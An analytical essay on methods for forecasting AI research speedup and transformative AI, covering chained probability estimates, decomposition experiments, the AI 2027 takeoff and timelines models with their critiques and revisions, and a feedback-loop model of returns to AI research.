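Carlsmith found an error by working backwards from his result. He had given existential catastrophe by 2070 a probability of 5%, and the development of the relevant AI systems by then 65%. Together these implied that if such systems were built, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe. He did not expect to feel that confident, so he decided that 5% was too low. The same check works for any chain. The forecaster with 7.6% for all five subclaims had given 40% to AUTOMATION, which implies a four in five chance that at least one of the other subclaims would be false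 even if AI did nearly all AI research by 2029. If that chance seems too high to her, at least one of her later numbers must be too low.

### Ten stages to transformative AI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) is the clearest case in AI forecasting of a long chain of multiplied probabilities. It was written by Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity. They entered it in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The contest defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The judges' probabilities for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%.

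Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took the definition to require deployment at scale, physical work included. They gave these probabilities, each conditional on the stages before it:

| Stage, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI exist | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% |
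| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The lowest probability, 16% for running cost, comes from a comparison with the human brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and give an 80% chance that AGI will need within a factor of 10,000 of that. They think computer hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain, and expect it to improve at most about 100-fold within 15 years. They get the 16% by combining their distributions for what the software will need and what the hardware will offer.

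They anticipate the charge of a multiple-stage fallacy and concede that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They answer the objection about alternative routes by saying that the stages are generic and don't assume particular algorithms. The one strong assumption is that AGI will run on conventional chips made in expensive factories. They answer the objection about conditioning by saying that several of their conditional probabilities differ a lot from the unconditional ones. They expect factories and power plants to be built much faster in a world on track for AGI than they are today, but they also expect more regulation and a higher risk of war, since a country like Russia might attack if it were being left behind.

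The preference for middling probabilities is harder to rule out. Six of the ten numbers lie between 40% and 70%. The explanations for the 60% on algorithms and the 40% on fast learning both begin "Hard to say", so those numbers reflect uncertainty more than evidence for a particular value. The average stage gets 58%, while a judge who gives the whole forecast 45% would need an average of 92%, though the judge could be the one who is wrong.

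The order of the stages raises another problem. If the world has already scaled up chips and power by 2043, a war over Taiwan, where most AI chips come from, has probably not stopped production. The 70% for avoiding derailment by war looks too low, then, if it is conditional on everything above it in the table. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that some stages might make more sense in another order. One could coherently read the 46% for chips and power as assuming no derailments, and the derailment figures as conditional only on the technical stages before chips and power. Even setting all five derailment stages to 100% raises the total only to 1.1%.

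The probabilities for the stages after running cost multiply to 10.4%, so someone certain that cheap, fast-learning AGI software was coming would still get no more than 10.4% with the essay's other numbers. Yet success at the running-cost stage would be evidence that AGI needs relatively few chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that manufacturing would be easy if AGI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. If AGI costs less than $25 an hour to run, a number near the lower end is more likely, so 46% seems low for the manufacturing stage.

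Events since 2023 bear mostly on the technical stages. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that fast learning would require new techniques for simulation or parallel training, because people take years to learn many skills, getting feedback on one attempt after another. AI companies now have such techniques, in the form of practice environments and problems with checkable answers. This is a reason to raise the 40% estimate for work a computer can check, and a weaker reason to raise it for work such as nursing or running a company.

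Running cost now looks like less of an obstacle than it did. Running the model for each of Kirgis and colleagues' two research agents cost less than $1,500 over six days. Even if an agent was active for only 60 of those 144 hours, that is less than $25 an hour, not counting the chips for its experiments. The agents were far from AGI, but they did skilled engineering more cheaply than anyone would have expected by 2026 based on the comparison with the brain.

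The world's supply of AI computing capacity is also growing, about 36-fold every three years at the current rate, although nobody knows how long investors will keep paying for this growth.

The evidence from coding and research agents has little to do with robots. AI progress has continued through 2026, but that is only a small part of the period in which it could be derailed. If the 30% risk of derailment by war were spread evenly over twenty years, getting through the first three would raise the chance of avoiding it from 70% to only about 74%.

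Suppose, for illustration, that these developments justify raising the probabilities to 80% for algorithms, 60% for fast learning and 60% for running cost. The total becomes 3%. Reaching the judges' range would also require rejecting several of the later numbers, which depend more on the essay's strict definition than on any mistake about AI software. AI could make AI research ten times faster without robots or mass deployment, so the 0.4% is not evidence against a large research speedup. Such a speedup would put some of the essay's numbers in doubt. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI would rapidly accelerate hardware progress because energy efficiency is close to physical limits, but faster software progress could also reduce how much hardware an AGI needs.

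### Experiments on splitting a judgement

Psychologists have tested whether breaking up a question makes the answer more accurate, though mostly with questions about quantities. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 business students questions with known answers, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States had produced in 1969. Half the students in each class answered directly. The others answered a series of smaller questions, and the experimenters combined their answers. For the question of how many postcards Philadelphia high schools had sent in for a radio contest, these students estimated the city's population, the share of people in high school, the share of pupils taking part and the number of cards each one wrote.

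Armstrong and colleagues scored each answer by the factor by which it missed the truth. If the true answer is 10, for example, 2 and 50 are both off by a factor of 5. Splitting the question did significantly better in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in only one. It helped most on the questions students knew least about. On the postcard question, the median error fell from a factor of 831 to 148 in one group and from 351 to 185 in another. It hardly changed on the number of American families, which students could already guess well. On the tobacco question, 64% of direct answers were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of answers reached by splitting the question.

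Splitting turned out to be less safe than this suggested. In a later experiment, reported in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong had 280 people make 1,078 estimates on ten problems. Splitting reduced the error on five of the six problems with answers in the millions or more. People asked directly for the number of car accidents a year were off by a factor of 93, while those given the split version were off by a factor of 1.9. They describe the typical gain on the six problems as about 20-fold, but they got that figure by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them gives a median improvement of three or four times.

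Splitting made estimates less accurate on three of the four problems with smaller answers. When asked how many people came to the United States from Argentina each year, people were off by a factor of 4.9 when they guessed directly and 47 when they worked through the parts. The parts included the population of the United States, so people had to estimate a much larger number and some tiny fractions instead of a number in the thousands. They also disagreed as much about each part as about the original question.

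MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting an estimate into parts helps when the target is very uncertain, when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole, and when the parts aren't all overestimated or all underestimated. Two estimates that are each 20% too high have a product that is 44% too high. People are also bad at noticing errors in extremely large numbers. A misprint in the 1975 paper turned 66.5 million postcards into 66.5 billion, and later papers repeated the figure uncorrected.

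How a question is split also changes people's answers. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a version in which one group of students saw six named causes and a category for all other problems, and attributed 7.8% of failures to "other". A second group saw the diagram without three of those causes (the starting system, the ignition system and mischief). Judging by the first group's answers, "other" should have risen to 46.8%, but the second group put it at only 14.0%.

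Expertise helped only a little. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience put "other" at 21.5% when those three causes were missing, but the answers of mechanics who saw the full diagram implied it should have been 44.1%. According to the abstract of *Fault Trees*, people also judged a cause more important when it was split into two branches.

Tversky and Koehler (1994) offer a general explanation in *Support Theory*. They propose that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Spelling out the ways something could happen makes it seem more likely, and spelling out the alternatives makes it seem less likely. When people judge the parts of an event separately, the probabilities they give tend to add up to more than the probability they give the whole. Kaufman's example is someone who gives 50%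 to war, 50% to war with Russia and 50% to war with China, which is consistent only if any war would be against both.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divided derailment into regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemics and depressions, and their five numbers imply a 62% chance that at least one of these stops AGI that would otherwise arrive. The theory implies that they would probably have given a lower number if they had asked themselves a single question about derailment. It doesn't establish which number would be more accurate, because a single vague question may lead forecasters to overlook real dangers, just as people shown the short diagram overlooked a faulty ignition.

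Estimating how much tobacco a country grows, as in these experiments, is a different task from judging whether an event will happen, so the results may not carry over. A 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues found surprisingly little research comparing decomposed forecasts with holistic ones. It cited a warning that splitting a forecast can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole or when the extra questions tire people out. niplav (2024), a pseudonymous writer who quotes the review, considered the evidence for multiplying probabilities weak and tested the method on a language model.

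GPT-4 answered 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had resolved after the model's training ended. It either gave a probability directly or listed necessary and sufficient conditions, estimated the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiplied those probabilities. The score was the average logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a score closer to zero is better. Direct answers scored −0.439 and decomposed answers scored −0.206. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 gave the true outcome a typical probability of 64% when answering directly and 81% when decomposing. niplav had given the opposite result a 75% probability.

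The comparison was not quite fair, because the prompt for direct answers allowed GPT-4 to write only a number, while the decomposition prompt required it to reason about the question in some detail. niplav now suspects that multiplication does push forecasts towards zero, but that the benefit of the extra reasoning outweighs this, and gives a 55% probability that a prompt asking only for step-by-step reasoning would do even better. The push towards zero could also have improved the score if most of the 100 questions resolved negatively. Current models reason at length before answering, so telling them to decompose a question may help less than it helped GPT-4.

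### Choosing what to split

The experiments support splitting quantities such as EFFORT when forecasting AI research speedup. Nobody has a good intuition for how many researchers' worth of work a company's chips could do. The two token counts behind Chan and colleagues' figure of 20 million are each easier to estimate, and there is no obvious reason for their errors to be correlated.

Splitting is less promising for probabilities. They lie between 0 and 1, so a direct guess can't be off by orders of magnitude, as a guess about postcards can, unless the event is extremely rare or nearly certain. Splitting is still worthwhile when each part has its own evidence. For instance, tests of AI agents bear on AUTOMATION, and the history of research productivity in other industries bears on RETURNS. Splitting is likely to do harm when the parts are no easier to judge than the whole. If a forecaster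 divided BREADTH into ten fields, such as biology, law and materials science, and required success in all of them, the result would depend mostly on how reluctant the forecaster is to assign probabilities as high as 95%.

A forecaster can look for mistakes by estimating the overall probability directly before looking at the product, then comparing the two. If her direct estimate is 30% but her stages multiply to 5%, she can ask whether she failed to condition each stage on the earlier ones, left out a route, or overlooked an obstacle when she made the direct estimate. Hickman advises trying several decompositions, averaging them with more weight on the ones that make the most sense, and then also considering intuition. Support theory suggests describing success and failure in equal detail, since listing only the ways to succeed or only the ways to fail will bias the estimate.

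Every list needs an entry for routes and obstacles that nobody has thought of, and the first number that comes to mind for it will probably be too small. The mechanics gave the missing causes about half the weight they should have, even though they knew cars far better than anyone knows the future of AI research.

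## Breaking the forecast into milestones and speed multipliers

Multiplying probabilities gives the chance of a large speedup by some date, but not how the speedup would build up or how long each stage would take. The best-known attempt to estimate that is part of AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain automates its coding in March 2027 and has superintelligent AI by December. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the estimates behind those nine months.

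They assume that the first of four milestones arrives in March 2027 and estimate the time from each one to the next:

- Superhuman coder: AI does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best coder and 30 times as fast. With 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers.
- Superhuman AI researcher: AI does the same for all of AI research, including choosing experiments and interpreting the results.
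- Superintelligent AI researcher: AI exceeds the best human researcher by twice the margin by which that person exceeds the company's median researcher.
- Artificial superintelligence: AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how many years people would need to cross it without AI help, with staff numbers and compute held fixed. Then they divide that estimate by a multiplier for how much AI speeds up the work at that stage. The multipliers are 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 at the four milestones. A multiplier of 5 means that a week with AI produces as much algorithmic progress as five weeks without it.

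These are speedups of algorithmic progress, not of capability. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that training compute accounts for about half of current progress, so they roughly halve a large multiplier to get the speedup of overall AI progress. By that rule, a tenfold speedup of overall progress would come shortly before the superhuman AI researcher.

Suppose a gap would take people 15 years. At a multiplier of 25 it takes 0.6 years, and at a multiplier of 5 it takes 3 years. In the simulation the multiplier rises during the gap, because AI keeps improving between milestones. If a gap needs H human-only years, and the multiplier grows exponentially from m₁ to m₂ as the work gets done, the calendar time is

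(H / m₁) × (1 − m₁/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

For 15 years and a multiplier rising from 5 to 25, this gives about 1.5 years. The same formula roughly reproduces the medians that Kokotajlo and Lifland got from their simulation:

| Gap | Human-only years | Multiplier | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 | 5 to 25 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.3 |
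| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 |

The forecast fits more than a century of human research into about a year. If the multiplier stayed at 5, the same research would take 23 years, so the forecast depends on the multiplier continuing to grow. The three median delays add up to nine months, but the median date for superintelligence is April 2028, 13 months after the superhuman coder. The median total is longer than the sum of the medians because some of the possible delays are very long.

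The 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The simulation treats the multipliers as known, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list as a limitation, so all of that uncertainty comes from the human-only years. Their upper figure for the last gap, which they think is probably too high, is a million human-only years. That would take 500 years even at 2,000 times the human pace.

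### Where the numbers came from

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the first gap by splitting it into three cases. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher, and a 25% chance that people could close the gap in about two years by building new training environments. They assign the remaining 60% to cases where the missing skills need much more compute or a scientific advance, and guess that closing the gap would then take about five years.

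The 19 years for the second gap come from assuming that each doubling of total research effort improves AI's research ability by the same factor, which is a strong assumption about returns to research. If it takes ten years of research to automate the company's median researcher and five more to reach a superhuman one, the second step multiplies total effort by 1.5. The next milestone is twice as large a jump in skill, so total effort must grow by 1.5², or 2.25 times, from 15 years to about 34, which adds 19 years. If the second step takes ten years instead of five, the same calculation gives 60 years instead of 19.

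To get the multiplier of 5, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding becomes about 100 times faster while experiments still take time to run. They then list ways faster coding could save compute. A company could concentrate its chips on the most promising project (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less compute on bugs (1.2 to 2) and design more informative experiments (1.1 to 1.5). They subtract up to 20% because copies of one AI share blind spots. The product is 5.8, which they lower to 5 and call "just a guess".

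The same kind of list gave a speed multiplier of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected because it felt too high. They preferred two other estimates. The first starts with everyone at the company working 30 times as fast on the same compute, so each person has a thirtieth as much compute per hour of work. They guess that this shortage would cut the gain from 30 to about 7. They then multiply by 3 for the extra researchers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, and reduce the result for lost diversity, which leaves 26. The second estimate starts from a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies, who on average thought AI progress would be about five times as fast if the company had 30 copies of everyone working 30 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland double that to cover algorithms alone and multiply by 2.5 for quality,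 which gives about 24.

The agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both contain the same factor of 2.5. That factor comes from a survey of eight of the forecasters' friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The estimate of how much having less compute slows researchers comes from a poll of six AI safety researchers. Their median answer was that with a tenth of the compute, they would work at 60% of their current pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies.

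The five employees also estimated the separate gains from better debugging, smaller experiments and so on. Multiplied together, these estimates averaged 14, nearly three times their direct answer. Support theory would predict something like this, since people tend to give the parts more weight than the whole. This gives some reason to suspect that the multiplier of 5, which comes from a similar list, is too high. But the list left out any help a superhuman coder would give in choosing experiments.

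For the multiplier of 250, Kokotajlo and Lifland again used estimates from their eight friends. The median estimate was that better choice of experiments alone would make a company of top researchers 3.25 times as fast as a company of median ones. A superintelligent researcher is two such gaps above the best human, and 3.25² is about 10, so they multiplied 25 by 10. The calculation holds only if better research judgement keeps increasing speed at the same rate far above the human range. They reached the final multiplier of 2,000, another eightfold increase, through a similar argument and an intuitive downward adjustment.

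We can roughly check this with Greenblatt's formula, in which the pace of research grows with labour to the power 0.55. Thirty times as many researchers working 30 times as fast amount to 900 times the labour, which would give a multiplier of about 42, so 25 is not excessive by that standard. But nobody knows whether a formula used for gains of a few times holds at 900. Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters from FutureSearch, who expected the first gap to take 0.55 years and the second one year, about two to three times as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland's own estimates.

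### The bet against Amdahl's law

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argues that speedups this large are possible only if AI speeds up nearly everything. By Amdahl's law, progress can't become more than 2,000 times faster if even 0.05% of the original work, or one hour in a 2,000-hour working year, continues at human speed. AI research includes cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and according to the essay, some of this work will probably be hard to automate.

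Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection. They imagine an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out, which takes half of researchers' time. If its choices make each experiment, say, five times as valuable, progress will be five times as fast without anyone working faster, even though Amdahl's law seems to limit the gain to a factor of two. The essay replies that AI research has many more than two ingredients, and better choices can't make up for every slow one.

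In the comments, one of the forecasters said their analysis already accounts for bottlenecks. Another commenter said a superhuman AI researcher would probably have to match the best human experts at almost everything except vision. The essay's author then agreed that the objection had mostly rested on a misunderstanding of the milestones. If AI must do every research task before it counts as a superhuman researcher, no remaining human task can slow it down afterwards. But an AI that can do everything may take much longer to build, so the objection becomes a doubt about the human-only years and the date of the first milestone.

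Experiments and training runs take time no matter who designs them or how the milestones are defined. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* works out what a 2,500-fold speedup might require. AI could get there by choosing experiments ten times better, learning five times as much from each, avoiding the bugs that ruin half of them, and using 1/25 as much compute per experiment, but any one of these would be a remarkable achievement.

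The original forecast was also too optimistic about training time. Its median for the last gap is two months, while the longest training runs take three months or more. Better algorithms could shorten those runs, but a company still has to train a new model before it benefits from most new ideas. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its model in August 2026, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model's forecast.

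### Several curves through the same data

The date of the superhuman coder comes from a separate model. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gives a substantial chance that one will arrive by the end of 2027. One of its methods extrapolates AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with a given success rate.

The most detailed criticism of this model came from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. In one version of the model, the time horizon starts at 15 minutes and takes 4.5 months to double, and each doubling after that takes 10% less time than the last. The doubling times (4.5, 4.05, 3.65 months and so on) add up to 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, at which point the time horizon is infinite. It would become infinite on the same date if AI could do only nanosecond tasks at the start, so the result hardly depends on what AI can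 do now. The forecasters had given this curve a little under half of their probability.

To show how little the data settled, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend by choosing which data points to trust. Two of AI 2027's forecasters had set very different time horizons for a superhuman coder, 1.5 months and 10 years, so each curve gives two dates:

| Assumption about the time horizon | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
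|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with help from AI | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast trend of 2024–2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at ten hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of them. Since then, mid-2026 has passed without a superhuman coder, which counts against the first two rows. Time horizons have also kept doubling about every four months, much faster than METR's long-run trend. That still leaves a range of several years.

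Kokotajlo and Lifland thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty for the mistakes and admitted that a graph they had shared widely did not represent the model. They dropped one argument for accelerating growth but defended the rest, because they thought tasks that take a thousand years would be little harder for AI than tasks that take a hundred. They also defended using judgement where data are missing. They first said the critique would not change their median much, but later said it plausibly would. The blogger Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, praised titotal's work but said most claims about the future of AI would fail much sooner under the same scrutiny.

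A broader complaint is that the results come mostly from the assumptions and the simulation adds little. For example, the forecasters fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but the simulation used dates they had chosen by judgement. Lifland said the curve had informed those choices. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* adds that the forecast builds intuitive guesses on other intuitive guesses, so confidence in the result should be lower than in any single step. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note to the takeoff forecast saying that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

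The complaint is fair for the medians. A one-line formula gives nearly the same medians as the takeoff simulation, and halving every multiplier doubles every calendar time. The simulation is more useful for estimating the range of outcomes, since few people could guess how three very uncertain gaps combine. Publishing the numbers also lets a sceptic identify the one that seems wrong. But someone who thought a one-year takeoff implausible has no reason to change their mind just because a simulation produced that result.

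### A scenario and the distribution behind it

AI 2027 is a scenario that describes one detailed path through the future, while the forecast behind it is a probability distribution over many possible paths. Their dates differ even when both start from a superhuman coder in March 2027. The scenario reaches superintelligence in December 2027, four months before the forecast's median and decades before the end of its 80% interval.

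In an interview that *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* quotes, Lifland gave a 20% chance that events would go at least as fast as in the scenario. He also thought 2027 or 2028 was the most likely year for superhuman coders to arrive. These views are consistent because the distribution has a long tail. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman coders a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030, and less in each later year. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030, and she thinks there is an 80% chance that they won't arrive in 2027.

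Extra detail lowers the probability further. If the story for 2027 includes ten more events, each 80% likely given the rest, the probability of the whole story is about 2%. It could still be the most likely story with that much detail, because each such story gets only a small share of the probability. Even the most likely detailed story will almost certainly be wrong about something. Yet readers may find a vivid sequence of events easier to believe than a date alone.

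For the same reason, one failed prediction is weak evidence against the forecast as a whole. In the scenario, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which the AI Futures Project says does not seem to have happened. That barely affects the probability that AI will automate coding by 2028.

### Revisions since 2025

Kokotajlo moved his own median from 2027 to 2028 within months of publication, and Lifland's updates to the timelines model in May 2025 pushed his dates back too. A larger change came in December, when AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both of the original models. It put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier forecast, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

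The new model's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had kept growing fast with newer AI models, so both forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time.

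In August 2026, AI Futures Project reported slightly earlier dates again and added two new ways of estimating them, by extrapolating the leading AI company's revenue and by extrapolating coding uplift. The forecasters prefer the second. In its simplest version, Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2 and expects an automated coder to correspond to an uplift of 20. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so he tracks uplift minus one, which he expects to double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

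The automated coder's arrival date depends much more on the doubling time than on current uplift. It arrives five months later if uplift is now 1.5 instead of 2, but 21 months later if the doubling time is ten months instead of five. Kokotajlo's main evidence for the doubling time is two surveys of Anthropic staff, in which estimated uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 within seven months. Taken literally, this implies a doubling time of two months. He chose a longer one because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-run trend and colleagues thought growth was slower. The first survey covered heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second a wider group of research staff, so some of the change could be due to who answered.

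All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. However, the same people chose the inputs for each method. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, but that they may have been subconsciously biased. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's output before setting his numbers.

The AI Futures Project also grades the scenario by comparing its pace with that of real events. In April it put real progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at roughly 70–90%. In the scenario, coding is automated 21 months after the start. At 75% of that pace it would take 28 months, so an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. The rise from 65% may not reflect faster progress, because the August grade left out some older predictions.

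An average over many predictions can also hide the one that matters most. Uplift in AI research was well behind the other measures, partly because the forecasters now think AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed. Revenue and benchmark scores could stay close to schedule while research speeds up much less than the scenario requires. Since August, all the project's forecasts have assumed that progress is as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, so the actual dates could easily be later.

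### Two authors, one model

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and the same data, but in April 2026 their medians for an automated coder were two years apart. Some of the difference comes from their estimates of the time horizon's current doubling time, which Kokotajlo put at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5. Suppose the horizon starts at one hour and must reach one working year, or 2,000 hours, for an automated coder. That requires about 11 doublings, which would take about 44 months at Kokotajlo's rate and 49 at Lifland's.

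The two forecasters may also differ in the horizon they require. Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, but the update mentions no such cut by Lifland. If Lifland required three years, he would need 1.6 more doublings than Kokotajlo, which would take another seven months. The two parameters together would then explain about a year of the gap, but less in the full model, where doublings can get faster over time.

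Another parameter describes how quickly AI's research judgement improves as models become more capable. It mainly affects what happens after coding is automated. Kokotajlo set it at 3, while Lifland set it at 2.1 and raised it to 2.3 in August after seeing early results from a new test of research judgement. Both estimate that a top researcher's judgement is worth about four times a median researcher's, so Kokotajlo expects a faster takeoff mostly because he thinks AI will acquire good judgement sooner.

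The rest of the gap between their dates probably comes from adjustments they make outside the model. Lifland adds time for mistakes nobody has found yet and for shortages of data. He did the same in 2025, when the model's date for a superhuman coder was December 2028 and his was 2030. He now thinks his own date looks better, but he adds less time now because the new model has had more testing. Kokotajlo accepts the model's date almost unchanged, and in August he moved it one month earlier to reflect how closely events had followed AI 2027. Better measurements of time horizons could bring their parameters closer, but Lifland and Kokotajlo would still disagree about how much to trust the model.

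## Breaking the forecast into a feedback loop

Kokotajlo and Lifland's multipliers contain assumptions about how quickly research gets harder, but these are hard to find. Economists make such assumptions explicit by treating AI research as a feedback loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and the extra effort improves the algorithms again. The forecast then depends on whether each pass through the loop brings a bigger or smaller improvement than the last.

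### The strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues give each link in the loop an elasticity. The first, a, is the percentage rise in capability from a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency. The second, b, is the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% gain in capability. The third, r, is the returns to research, the percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency from a 1% gain in research effort. A 1% gain in efficiency then leads to a further gain of a × b × r percent. If the product is 0.5, the first 1% leads to 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, and the total never passes 2%. If the product is 1.1, each gain is larger than the one before, and progress speeds up without any new researchers or chips.

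The same condition follows from an equation that economists often use for research. If A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort, then, leaving out a constant, progress per year is

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here λ is the gain from adding parallel effort, so doubling the effort multiplies the pace by 2^λ. The other exponent, β, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, R^λ × A^(−β). Because effort grows in proportion to A^(ab), the growth rate is proportional to A^(λab − β). It rises as algorithms improve if λab is greater than β, or in other words if

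(λ/β) × a × b > 1

The ratio λ/β is r. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, growth in effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Researchers can therefore estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, without knowing λ or β.

A loop with a strength below one still speeds up research. In the long run, a loop of strength s multiplies the effect of any outside push, such as hiring more people, by 1/(1 − s). At a strength of 0.5, the loop doubles the effect.

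The strength of the feedback loop can also change over time. AI may be good at improving some parts of the training process and useless for others. Some improvements also have a limit, so if a program uses 50% of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double the program's efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then slows until AI can also improve the parts that are holding it back.

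### An estimate for today

To estimate r, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Research staff and chips have each also roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many benchmarks. Across models, 1% more training compute goes with about 0.065 extra points, and they assume that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency does the same. They treat the index as the natural logarithm of capability, so *a* is 6.5. (A different scale would change *a* and *b* but not their product.) For the loop to sustain itself, 0.065 points must add 1% to research effort, so a full point must add about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold at Anthropic if switching to the newer model made the company's research 15% more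 productive.

No one has measured that directly. But Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineering at all. If AI went from no help to the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, each of the 16 points added about 9%. The strength of the loop is then 6.5 × ln(4)/16, or 0.56. Other inputs give quite different results:

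| Returns to research | Uplift over 16 points | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.56 |
| 1.9 | 2 | 0.54 |
| 1.9 | 4 | 1.07 |

Even if the fourfold uplift were accurate, it would be too high for this formula because it covers only labour. Greenblatt's formula converts it to a 2.1-fold rise in total research effort, which lowers the strength from 0.56 to 0.31. The models also differ, since staff were asked about Claude Mythos Preview while the 16 points end at Opus 4.8.

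However, an average over 16 points may hide a steep recent rise. Uplift was 1.25 in the first staff survey Kokotajlo relied on and 4 in the second. If half of the 16 points came between the two surveys, each point added about 16%, and the strength over that period was 0.95. That is probably too high, since the surveys weren't fully comparable. But Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect of each point is growing. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

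Spending data could give an estimate that doesn't depend on surveys. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, the share it spends on an input equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1%. Work from 2023 implies that raising a model's score by one point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of it. With r at 1, the loop would then sustain itself only if companies spent at least half of their research budgets on running AI researchers. If they spent 10%, the loop's strength would be between 0.1 and 0.2.

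Companies don't publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. It may be rising fast, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The spending method could also underestimate the loop, because companies may not yet know how much to spend on such a new tool.

The estimate of r is no more certain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, r is 2.1 and a fourfold uplift gives a strength of 1.18. But if companies now run so many agents that research effort has grown more than threefold a year, the same efficiency data give a lower r.

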